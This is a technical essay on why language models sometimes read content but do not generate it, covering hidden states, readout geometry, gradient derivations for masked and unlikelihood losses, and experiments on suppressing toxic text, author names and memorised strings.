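# Suppressed generation in language models: missing representation or blocked readout

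## Representation, readout and four ways generation can fail

A language model shows suppressed generation when it makes good use of some content that it reads but does not produce that content. Developers sometimes want this, for example so that a model can recognise toxic or copyrighted text without writing any. It can also be an accident of training. In either case, the question is whether the model lacks an internal representation of the content or only the path from that representation to the output.

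Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, trained a model of about one billion parameters on short texts about invented authors, excluding the authors' names from the training loss. They then asked it what one of these authors, Roshni Rahman, is best known for. The model answered correctly without using the name: "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit". This answer alone proves little, because before that training the model also began its answer with "She", though it went on to describe an Indian actress. The rates across all questions are better evidence. Authors' names appeared in 57.5% of outputs before the training and 4.1% after it. The name was in the question, so the model only had to copy it, but it mostly didn't. Explaining this result requires an account of how a model gets from reading a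 token to writing one.

### From hidden state to token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. A model represents some content if its hidden states carry information about that content, whether or not the model uses that information.

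After the last layer comes the readout, or unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, that means about 152,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each. The score of a token $v$, called its logit, is the dot product of its row $w_v$ with the last hidden state $h$ (after a normalisation step):

$$\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$$

The dot product is large when two long vectors point the same way and zero when they stand at right angles. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities,

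$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

and ordinary training lowers the next-token loss, $-\log p$ of the token that actually comes next, at every position. Only differences between logits matter. A choice between tokens $a$ and $b$ depends on $h \cdot (w_a - w_b)$ and on nothing else in the hidden state.

The hidden state at a given position starts out representing the token just read, but it is trained to predict the token that follows. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, decoded the intermediate states of Gemma-2-2B into tokens to find the layer at which this switch happens. At a position holding the word "musical", the states decoded to "musical" up to layer 20 and to "instrument" from layer 21 on (the actual next word was "chord"). Averaged over 1,000 passages, the switch came at around layer 17 of 26. A piece of content can therefore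 be looked for at its reading position, where the model has just taken in the token, or at its writing position, just before the token would appear, where the model would have to predict it. Rahman's name has its reading positions in the middle of the question and a writing position at the end of the question, where the answer begins.

Researchers use several tools to examine and alter these states. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a label from hidden states. A lens turns an intermediate hidden state into scores over the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the readout directly to that state, which, as *U-Space* (2026) explains, treats the layers in between as if they did nothing. The Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the average linear effect of those layers before the readout. Fine-tuning continues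 the training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of texts. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) takes fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them, built from two narrow matrices. Steering adds a vector to hidden states while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Availability and expression

We can't tell from outputs alone whether a wrong answer comes from the hidden state or from the readout. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both whether information is available, meaning that a linear probe can decode it from the hidden state, and whether it is natively expressed, meaning that the model's own readout scores the right answer higher than the wrong one. In the paper's example, "The keys to the cabinet" should be followed by "are". A very early checkpoint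 of Pythia-1B scores "is" higher, but when the same hidden state is multiplied by the finished model's readout, "are" scores higher.

The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gain from the borrowed readout depends on how the two matrices happen to be oriented. Over a whole set of such phrases, the borrowed readout raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925, but accuracy fell to 0.566 when He and colleagues rotated that readout to match the early one as closely as possible. Their better evidence comes from the larger Pythia-6.9B. After 512 training steps, a probe could tell singular from plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

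Such a gap can appear even with a linear probe. The readout is also a linear map, as *RepProbe* (2026) points out, so a linear probe on the last hidden state has no more capacity than the readout. In that study of video models that count repeated actions, a probe recovered the count from this state. But when the choice was between number words, each model's output favoured a single word, "fifteen" in one model and "eighteen" in the other. The results can differ because a probe learns its direction from the labels, whereas the readout's rows are already fixed. Availability is a fairly weak property, since it means only that some linear map could extract the information, whether or not any later computation in the model does.

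### The four cases

Content can fail to appear in the output for four reasons.

1. Absent: no hidden state carries the content at any position.
2. Not computed: hidden states carry the content at the reading position, but the model never computes it at the writing position.
3. Misaligned: the hidden state at the writing position carries the content along a direction that the readout rows do not pick up.
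4. Outranked: the content reaches the logits, but other tokens score higher, or a constant offset hides the difference.

A model may lack a representation of the answer because the task is too hard for it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether an ant that makes four to six moves on a grid ends up at a stated point. Probes reached an AUC of 0.58 and the model's logits 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of true from false. The probes therefore found almost no information for the model to express. This rules out only a representation that a linear probe can decode, since a nonlinear one could produce the same scores.

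The reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot get from B back to A, is the clearest example of content that a model reads but does not compute where it is needed. Some training methods fix this by hiding tokens and making the model fill them in. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested such methods on models of up to 4 billion parameters. When they never hid A, the models read it repeatedly but never had to infer it from B, and accuracy on the reversed question was 0% on all three datasets tested this way. Accuracy was between 17% and 100%, depending on the dataset and method, when A was among the hidden tokens.

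Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that a transformer uses its lower layers to represent an entity it reads and its upper layers to represent an entity it is about to write, and that training fails to link the two. This would explain why being able to read an entity is not enough to write it. In support, they found that ordinary transformers learn reversal well when each entity is a single learned vector instead of a name made of several tokens. A production model shows a hint of the same division. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found one group of internal features for "capital" and another for "say a capital", and suppressing the first group weakened the second. If representing a concept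 and saying it use separate machinery, a model could represent a concept without being able to say it. However, this is a single traced example, and the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

I should be careful to keep two situations apart within this case.

In the reversal tests, A is not in the prompt, so the model has to recall it from its weights. Rahman's name is in the prompt, so attention would only have to carry it forward. Both count as case 2 if the name is missing at the writing position, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally hard to repair.

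Counting is the standard example of misalignment. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found that probes on Qwen3-8B recover the number of items in a passage almost perfectly, including at the writing position, yet the direction that encodes the count is nearly perpendicular to the readout rows for the digits (cosine at most 0.032). Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be about as close to perpendicular, so the small cosine means little by itself. A probe for the token the model goes on to predict provides a more informative comparison. Its direction had a cosine of 0.115 with the readout, about three times the figure for the count in the same test.

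Villuri and colleagues report an unusually pure example of outranked content. They asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and it answered YES every time, although half the conclusions did not follow. Yet the gap between the YES and NO logits was usually wider for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUC 0.89). The YES logit was always higher, and the gap was on average 4.6 standard deviations from the point where the answer would flip. Subtracting one fitted number from the gap raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

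### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. At the writing position, the first is always 1, and the second is $+1$ if the question is about Roshni Rahman and $-1$ if it is about Evelyn Desmet, another of the invented authors. There are three candidate tokens: "She", with readout row $(2, 0)$, "Roshni", with $(1, a)$, and "Evelyn", with $(1, -a)$. Here $a$ measures how strongly the name logits depend on the second coordinate. For a question about Rahman, $h = (1, 1)$, and the logits are as follows.

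| $a$ | "Roshni" | "Evelyn" | "She" | Probability of "Roshni" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.72 |

With $a = 0$ the content is misaligned. A probe on the second coordinate tells the authors apart without error, but the two names have equal logits whichever author the question is about. Lowering the logit of "She" far enough would make the model write a name, but either name would be equally likely. With $a = 0.5$ the content is outranked, because the right name has a higher logit than the wrong one but "She" has a higher logit than both. Subtracting 1 from the logit of "She" makes "Roshni" the most likely token, with a probability of 0.51, and the same subtraction makes "Evelyn" the most likely token when the question is about Desmet. With $a = 2$ the model writes the right name without any adjustment.

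The two cases differ in degree, since any $a$ above zero already puts the names in the right order, and real failures can mix them. The digit rows in Qwen3-8B are shorter than most, which puts digits at a disadvantage against the rest of the vocabulary. When Garcia doubled or tripled the length of these rows, accuracy over the full vocabulary rose from 0% to about 26.5%, roughly what the model scored when it could choose only among digits. That part of the failure came from other tokens outranking the digits. Raising accuracy further, to about 60%, took training that also changed the directions of the rows.

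In case 2, by contrast, the hidden state at the writing position is $(1, 0)$ for both authors, whatever the states in the middle of the question contain. Every possible row gives the two authors the same score, so no change to the readout can separate them.

### What each case predicts

| Case | Probe | Lens at the writing position | Repair of the readout alone | Repair of earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
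| 1. Absent | Fails everywhere | Shows nothing | No gain on new examples | Works only by teaching the content |
| 2. Not computed | Succeeds at the reading position, fails at the writing position | Shows nothing | No gain on new examples | Works |
| 3. Misaligned | Succeeds at the writing position | Does not favour the right token at the last layer | Works | Works |
| 4. Outranked | Succeeds at the writing position | Ranks the right token above its rivals but below the winner | Works, sometimes with one number | Works |

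Testing a retrained readout on new examples matters because it can memorise the examples it trained on. The last column is the least useful for telling the four cases apart. Changes to earlier layers can supply a missing computation, but they can also turn a misaligned state towards the existing readout rows or raise a token's score above its competitors' scores, so a successful repair in those layers is consistent with three of the four cases.

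In Garcia's counting experiments, retraining only the nine digit rows raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among digits, but accuracy was 0% when it generated text freely. A LoRA on the attention layers reached 83.1% in free generation. The count had not been missing from the writing position, since probes had found it there. After the LoRA, the correct digit's median rank in the vocabulary under the logit lens went from about 55,000 to 1, which is consistent with the earlier layers now producing a state that the readout can use.

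A logit lens can fail at a middle layer merely because later layers have not yet transformed the representation, so only a failure at the last layer is evidence of misalignment. Different lenses also recover different answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) applied the logit lens and a trained variant to questions that models had answered wrongly. Of the questions where at least one lens recovered the correct answer, both did so for only 36% to 59%.

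### Why "missing or blocked" is too coarse

Much of the literature distinguishes two kinds of failure. Garcia asks whether transformers fail to represent counts or fail to convert them into tokens. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) divides factual errors into facts a model never encoded and facts it encoded but cannot recall, and reports that the strongest of 13 models encode over 95% of the facts tested. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) uses a finer scheme, sorting the errors of vision-language models into those where the answer follows a trained bias, those where the correct answer is present in the middle layers but lost by the end, and those where it is present in neither place. Villuri and colleagues formally define three regimes, which correspond to cases 1, 3 and 4.

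In case 2, hidden states carry the content whenever the model reads it, but the model lacks a computation that would produce it at the writing position. The content is therefore not missing from the model's representations, and the readout isn't blocked either, because there is nothing to block at the writing position. A probe at the reading position, the most natural place to look, will still detect the content.

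## What the training loss does to each part of the model

Which of the four cases a training method produces depends on which parts of the model its loss changes. We can use calculus to derive how the loss changes the readout and the last hidden state. We can derive much less about the layers below, and several claims about them that seem to follow from the loss are conjectures.

### Ordinary training

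Training moves every weight in the model a small step against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Suppose the text continues with token $t$. The loss at that position is

$$L = -\log p_t = -\ell_t + \log \sum_u e^{\ell_u}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to a logit $\ell_v$ is $e^{\ell_v} / \sum_u e^{\ell_u}$, which is just $p_v$. The first term contributes $-1$ if $v$ is the target and nothing otherwise. Writing $y_v = 1$ for the target and $y_v = 0$ for every other token,

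$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_v} = p_v - y_v$$

This is the error on token $v$. Since $\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$, the chain rule turns the errors into a gradient for each readout row and a gradient for the hidden state:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = (p_v - y_v)\,h \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_v (p_v - y_v)\,w_v$$

The target's row moves towards the hidden state, by an amount proportional to $1 - p_t$. Every other row moves away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. The row gradients sum to zero, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) show in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, so with plain gradient descent one row gains only at the expense of the others. The hidden state moves towards the target's row and away from the probability-weighted average of all rows. (A hidden state is not a stored weight, so what training really changes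 is the layers that produce it.)

Each row therefore learns from the error on its own token, while the layers below receive only a combination of all the errors. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that 95% to 99% of the norm of the logit gradient does not reach the layers below the readout across five model families, and they argue that this slows training considerably. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) separated the effect of the compressed gradient from that of a narrower readout and could not establish that the compression does any harm. This disagreement does not affect the two formulas, which both papers use as their starting point.

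### Masked loss and unlikelihood loss

Wang and colleagues give each token $x_i$ a label $l_i$, which is 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 if it is not, and train on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \Big[\, l_i\, f(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + (1 - l_i) \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \Big]$$

Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss. Masked loss, one of two choices of $f$ for high-risk tokens, sets $f = 0$. This makes all the errors at that position zero, so the position doesn't update any readout row or send a gradient to its own last hidden state.

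Unlikelihood loss sets $f = \log(1 - p)$. If $c$ is the high-risk token, the gradient is $p_c$ for its own logit and $-p_v\,p_c/(1-p_c)$ for the logit of any other token $v$. There is a neater way to see what this does. The unlikelihood loss and the ordinary loss on $c$ both depend on the model only through $p_c$, so for every weight in the model

$$\nabla\big[-\log(1-p_c)\big] = -\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\,\nabla\big[-\log p_c\big]$$

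At that position, the gradient of unlikelihood loss is therefore the ordinary training gradient for the token, reversed and multiplied by the token's odds. The two gradients are equally strong when the token's probability is 0.5. At 0.01, the unlikelihood gradient is about a hundredth as strong as the ordinary one, so it weakens as training makes the token less likely.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced this loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop models from repeating themselves. Their version also trains the model on the true next token at the same position, so probability taken from the penalized token can move to the true one. Wang and colleagues can't do that, because at a high-risk position the true next token is the one they want to suppress. Instead, the other logits rise in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

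### One update by hand

In the earlier two-dimensional example with $a = 0.5$, the hidden state is $(1, 1)$, and the rows are $(2, 0)$ for "She", $(1, 0.5)$ for "Roshni" and $(1, -0.5)$ for "Evelyn". The probabilities are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The training text continues with "Roshni".

If we hold the hidden state fixed and update the rows with a step size of 0.5, each logit changes by minus its gradient, because $h \cdot h = 2$. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient for "Roshni" is $0.33 - 1 = -0.67$, so its row moves to $(1.33, 0.83)$ and its logit rises from 1.5 to 2.17. Under unlikelihood loss, the gradient is $+0.33$, so the row moves to $(0.83, 0.33)$.

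| Update | Logit of "Roshni" | Logit of "Evelyn" | Logit of "She" | Probability of "Roshni" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked loss (nothing changes) | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary loss on "Roshni" | 2.17 | 0.38 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Unlikelihood loss on "Roshni" | 1.17 | 0.56 | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary loss in another text, where "She" comes next | 1.17 | 0.38 | 2.45 | 0.20 |

The last line assumes a second text that produces the same hidden state but continues with "She". It is included because most updates in masked training are of this kind. The row for "Roshni" then moves exactly as it does under unlikelihood loss, since its gradient is $p_c h$ in both cases. Masking a token therefore protects it only at positions where that token comes next in the text.

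When Wang and colleagues masked names, names became very rare in the outputs. They conclude that removing the incentive to write a name is enough to cause this. Training on the unmasked tokens may also have played a part, because none of them were names and each one made names slightly less likely. We can't tell from the output rates alone how much each cause contributed.

The ordinary loss would move the hidden state in the direction $(-0.55, 0.40)$. Unlikelihood loss would move it in the direction $(0.27, -0.20)$, which is the first vector reversed and multiplied by the odds. The second coordinate distinguishes Rahman from Desmet. Ordinary training on the name strengthens it, while unlikelihood loss weakens it at first. Further unlikelihood steps would make the coordinate negative for Rahman and positive for Desmet, and a probe could distinguish the authors just as well from the flipped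 signs.

### A row with no upward pull

Adding up the gradient for the row of token $c$ over all positions $j$ in the training text gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_c} = -\sum_{\text{next token is } c} (1-p_c)\,h_j \;+\; \sum_{\text{next token is not } c} p_c\,h_j$$

The first sum pulls the row towards states where the token belongs, and the second pushes it away from states where the model wrongly assigned it probability. If the mask covers every occurrence of the token, the first sum disappears, and nothing is left to turn the row towards contexts where the token fits. This derivation predicts a row that is both outranked and misaligned.

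The pushes are strong enough to matter in practice. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a six-layer model and switched off parts of this gradient for the rarest fifth of the vocabulary, always keeping the pull. Perplexity on the rare tokens, which is higher when the model gives the right token less probability, was almost ten times as high when common targets could push the rare rows as when they could not. The model was small, and its rare tokens still received the pull on the occasions when they were targets, which a fully masked token never would.

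With plain gradient descent, the push would shrink as $p_c$ falls. But most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that this scales up the updates of rare tokens. For the same reason, a masked token's row should keep moving at nearly full speed even when its gradients are tiny, as long as they keep pointing the same way. How far a row drifts in a real run would have to be measured.

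Real masks also miss some occurrences of a token. A single unmasked occurrence pulls with weight $1 - p_c$, and an ordinary position pushes with weight $p_c$. At a probability of 0.001, one missed occurrence therefore offsets about a thousand pushes from similar states, before Adam's rescaling. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered French phrases in English documents. A mask applied late in training, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, acts on rows that earlier training has already shaped. The clean prediction holds only for a token that developers mask everywhere and from the start.

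### Training the reading and writing positions

Each position can attend to earlier ones, so the loss at one position trains the computation in the layers below the readout at that position and all earlier ones. Masking a token removes the loss at its writing position, and with it the signal that would have trained earlier positions to compute information useful for predicting the token. The losses at later positions remain and can still train the state at the token's reading position through attention.

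Wang and colleagues say that only this route trains the hidden state of a high-risk token. That is true for every token in a run of masked tokens except the last. The model predicts the first unmasked token from the last masked token's hidden state, so the loss on that prediction also trains that state.

Losses at later positions can train a model to compute a representation at a position where it has no use. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) showed this with a two-layer transformer on an artificial task. The correct output sometimes required the sum of a sine function over the ten previous inputs. Probes found that the model computed the sine of each input as soon as it read it, although only later positions needed the value. When Wu and colleagues blocked the gradients from later positions, the error in one setting rose from 0.003 to 1.03,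 not far below the 1.26 error of a model that always outputs zero.

The effect was weaker in ordinary language. The same blocking only slightly reduced the performance of models the size of GPT-2, apparently because most features that help predict the next token are also the ones later tokens need. It reduced the performance of Pythia 2.8B more. If this carries over, small models might represent masked passages less well than large ones, since no next-token loss inside such a passage produces useful features as a by-product. This is a conjecture, and the same layers may learn enough from the unmasked text they also process.

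When the loss on a token is masked, the last hidden state at the writing position gets exactly zero gradient, because later tokens attend only to the states of lower layers. Losses on later tokens do send gradient to those lower states, but later positions can attend to the masked token itself, so predicting it one step earlier would rarely help them. So nothing trains the top of the model to anticipate a masked token at the writing position, and plausibly nothing trains the lower layers to do so either.

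Even without a training signal for a computation, a model may still perform it, because the weights are the same at every position. A model that has learned to copy names in other texts might copy a masked name too. But copying doesn't always generalise that easily. Godey and Artzi trained a model with 106 million non-embedding parameters on sequences that repeat a single symbol. With a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols, it failed to learn the pattern properly at any learning rate they tried, although each symbol appeared about 300 times.

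Unlikelihood loss reverses the ordinary gradient at the writing position, so the gradient still carries information about where the forbidden token would have come next. A model can reduce this loss by lowering the token's logit everywhere, but that worsens its predictions where the token is harmless. To lower the logit only where the token would have come next, the model has to detect those places. This suggests that a model trained with unlikelihood loss would hold more information about the token at the writing position than one trained with masked loss. Probing two otherwise identical models on new texts would test this.

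When training lowers a token's logit, part of the drop comes from the change in the hidden state, part from the change in the token's row of the readout matrix, and part from the two changing together, as He and colleagues point out. The relative size of these parts depends partly on how fast the readout learns compared with the other layers. They varied this relative speed in their experiments.

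### When input and output share a matrix

Some models use a single matrix at both ends, so that a token's readout row is also the vector the model takes in when it reads that token. This is called weight tying. The Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters do it, and the larger ones don't. With $e_i$ for the input vector at position $i$, the gradient of a tied row is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_c} = \sum_j (p_c - y_c)\,h_j \;+\; \sum_{i:\,x_i = c} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i}$$

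Here the first sum runs over the positions whose next token is not masked. Masking removes the pull from this sum and leaves the second sum intact. It still follows from the formulas that whenever the model reads the masked token, losses at later positions adjust the token's embedding, which is also its readout row.

It is less clear whether these adjustments make the token easier to generate. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, trained a tied OLMo-1B and found that about 70% of the shared matrix's gradient norm came from the output side over the first 1,000 steps. For a masked token, the input side would presumably have a larger share. But a vector that works well as an input embedding does not necessarily help the model output that token. In an untied OLMo-1B, the input vectors and readout rows of the same tokens had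 an average cosine of only 0.57, even after the best linear map between the two matrices.

In a tied model, however, a masked name could still score fairly well where a name is due, without ever having been a target. A model uses most names in much the same way when it reads them, so the input-side gradients could draw the masked name's vector close to those of other names. Ordinary training also turns those other vectors towards the states where a name is due. The pushes from the output side could also impair how the model reads the masked name, because they change the same vector. Only an experiment, such as training tied and untied models with the same mask, can decide between these possibilities.

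Whether a model ties its input and output embedding matrices matters for the results of Wang and colleagues, who used OLMo-1B. The February 2024 release of that model ties them, but the July release does not. Wang and colleagues don't state which release they used, but it was probably the February one.

### From a fact back to a name

Training on a sentence about Roshni Rahman with her name masked from the loss teaches the model to get from the name to the fact. The reversal curse shows that this need not teach it to get from the fact to the name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the problem to the direction of the training signal. The sentence "A is B" directly trains the prediction of B from A, but no term in its loss trains the prediction of A from B. The ordinary loss still trains the model to predict A from whatever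 comes before it, and masking A removes that training too.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a very simple model, a one-layer transformer with fixed attention weights. They gave each entity its own coordinate and represented the reverse relation by the negative of the forward one. After long enough training on forward facts alone, the model answers a reverse question by giving the correct name exactly the same logit as every other name, so its output contains no information about which name is right.

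The contexts in which the name is a target also matter. One dataset used by Coda-Forno and colleagues contains 1,000 entities in 40,000 statements, and they withheld only 200 of the reversed statements from training. Nearly every entity was therefore a target in some other statement, and the model had seen thousands of examples of the relations stated in both directions. After ordinary training, it still got almost none of the 200 right.

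Ma and colleagues got around this without stating the fact in reverse. They added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" to the forward facts and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented pairs. Accuracy on the reverse questions rose from zero to about 50%. It was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, and 10% when they were three tokens long. A simpler sentence, "The name of Alice is Alice", did not work. So a model can learn to produce a name in a context where that name was never a training target, but in these experiments the name was always a target in some other context.

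When training fixes the reversal failure, it seems to do so by adding a second memory. In the decoder-only models that Coda-Forno and colleagues repaired, a linear probe on the step from one fact to another could not distinguish reversed facts from unrelated ones. A fact and its reverse could still be linked nonlinearly. But if models store the two directions separately, a better readout cannot recover the second direction from a model that has learned only the first.

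### Learning what was never a target

The main counter-argument is that models can infer things that don't appear in any training text by connecting separate pieces of their training data, which is called out-of-context reasoning. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a model learns that one man lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that a second man, Mike, lives in Japan. It should then be able to answer that Mike speaks Japanese.

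Rathi and Radford wanted models without medical knowledge and compared two ways of filtering medical tokens. One masks the loss on those tokens but leaves them visible, and the other also replaces them with a placeholder. Masking alone keeps the surrounding text coherent, but they warn that it may let the model form substantial representations of the tokens it is not supposed to learn. They cite work on out-of-context reasoning in support.

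The objection is strong if the aim is to suppress a meaning. A mask may cover an offensive term but not the sentences that explain it, quote it or reply to it. The model still trains on those sentences, and it could later express the same idea in words it was trained to predict.

The objection is weaker for one particular string. In the Japanese example, the word "Japanese" is a target whenever the text is about the first man, so the inference gives the model a new use for a word it can already write. Ma and colleagues prove that, in their one-layer model, the repaired reversal task is equivalent to a task of this kind. Every name is a target somewhere in that task too. Out-of-context reasoning could therefore supply the missing computation at the writing position but leave the row of a fully masked token as badly placed as before.

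Names complicate this because they usually consist of several tokens that also occur in other words. Their rows still receive plenty of pull from those words, so masking mainly removes the computation that would choose the right tokens in the right order. Masking an ordinary name should therefore produce mostly case 2, while masking a single-token word from the start of training should also produce cases 3 and 4. One could test this by retraining only the masked token's row on some contexts and checking whether the model then writes the token in others. If it does, the state at the writing position already carried the content.

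## Pretraining experiments that let a model read but not write

Several groups have trained models with selected tokens masked from the loss. Most wanted to know whether masking stops a model from writing those tokens, and few looked for the suppressed content inside the model. The loss rewards learning from a masked token only if that token helps predict unmasked ones. The results therefore still help locate the suppressed content, because the experiments differ in how much of the unmasked text depended on the masked tokens.

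### Toxic text

Wang and colleagues call their method SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate). To study toxicity, they took a checkpoint of OLMo-1B from shortly before the end of its pretraining and finished the training on about 4 billion tokens. They replaced about 5% of this text with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter used for the model's original training data. The model had seen little toxic text before because of that filter.

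A classifier scored every sentence in the Reddit documents. Of their 212 million tokens, 97 million were in harmless sentences, 81 million in possibly toxic ones and 34 million in definitely toxic ones. In one model, Wang and colleagues masked the possibly and definitely toxic tokens, about 3% of all the training tokens. In another, they applied unlikelihood loss to only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalising the possibly toxic ones as well had slightly degraded the model. The second model learned to predict possibly toxic text as usual, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the unlikelihood loss.

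The generation test had each model continue 2,000 prompts, always taking the most probable token, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity classifier. The understanding test trained a linear probe on each model's last-layer hidden states to separate toxic from harmless online comments. A model trained on all the Reddit text with the ordinary loss wrote much more toxic text than the others, including the two SLUNG models. But probes on the SLUNG models' hidden states did better than probes on the ordinary model's. Training on the harmless Reddit sentences alone did not improve the probe, so the improvement came from the toxic sentences and not from Reddit's general style. The same pattern held after instruction tuning.

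These results show no sign that masking a passage makes a small model worse at representing it, at least for a category as broad as toxicity. The reason the masked model did better than the ordinary one is less clear. The last hidden state is mostly used to predict the next token, so a model that never has to predict the next toxic word may keep more information there about the text it has read. If so, the advantage should shrink or disappear with a probe on a middle layer.

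The probe was run on comments that someone else had written, so it shows that the model recognises toxic text it reads, but not what the hidden state contains where a toxic word would come next. The generation test doesn't show this either, because it reveals only the top-ranked token. The result would be the same whether a toxic word ranked second or the model could not produce it at all. Wang and colleagues ran no lens, relearning or steering test, any of which might have distinguished the two cases.

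Perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.1 with masked loss, 17.4 with ordinary loss on everything and 17.9 with unlikelihood loss. This is some evidence that unlikelihood loss works partly by making a whole style of writing less likely, including harmless sentences. Masked loss also worked better with larger amounts of toxic text. In a smaller series with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, adding more toxic tokens improved the masked model's probe score and raised its toxic output only a little, but each setting was run only once.

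### Names that answers leave out

The study of invented authors was a fine-tuning experiment. Wang and colleagues trained OLMo-1B for three epochs on answers about the authors, without the questions, and then asked it the questions. GPT-4o judged whether OLMo-1B's answers were correct.

| Training | Answers with an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
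| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked loss on names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The fairest baseline for the two SLUNG models is the 34.3% rate after ordinary training. The untrained model's rate is higher because it copies the question, and fine-tuning reduced this copying even when names were targets. Masking still removed almost nine tenths of the names relative to the 34.3% baseline.

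Training on the unmasked words also makes names less probable. In the limit, the model would never write a name where another word could fit, however well it could produce one. So we can't tell from the low rate of names whether the model has lost the ability to write them.

A prompt that only a name can complete, such as "The author's full name is", would be a better test because there are few competing words for the training to favour. Wang and colleagues do not report results for such prompts.

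Both SLUNG models gave fewer fully correct answers than the ordinary one. Masking may have weakened what the models learned about the authors, but a simpler possibility is that leaving the name out of an answer makes the facts harder to recall. In the training texts, facts about an author often follow closely after the name, so a model that begins its answer with "Roshni Rahman" recreates that context and can continue as it did in training. A model that begins with "She" has to use the name in the question, which is further back and in a kind of sentence it did not see in training. Comparing the ordinary model's accuracy on answers with and without the name could test this.

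### Strings with only one continuation

Two other studies used prompts that leave little choice about what comes next. In *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 (125 million parameters) on company emails, 100 of which contained the same invented signature. When prompted with the signature's first lines, the model completed it in all 100 samples after ordinary training and in none after training with the signature masked. They counted only exact copies of the 59-token signature, so a sample with the right phone number but one wrong letter elsewhere would have counted as a failure.

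Their other experiment shows more about reading. They inserted the phrase "milk represent particular" into 100 emails and ended each with a sentence announcing a watermark. They masked the phrase from the training loss but trained the model on the watermark sentence. When a prompt contained the phrase, the model wrote the watermark in 89% of samples, compared with 75% for a model trained without the mask. When the prompt was empty, the masked model never wrote the phrase in 100 samples, while the unmasked model wrote it in 6.

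This is better evidence of understanding than a probe can give, because the model's own later computation uses the phrase. But zero in 100 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The main results also don't show how often the watermark appears after prompts without the phrase, which is needed to be sure that the phrase triggers it. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper involving the same two researchers, reports that hidden states still encode the identity of masked tokens.

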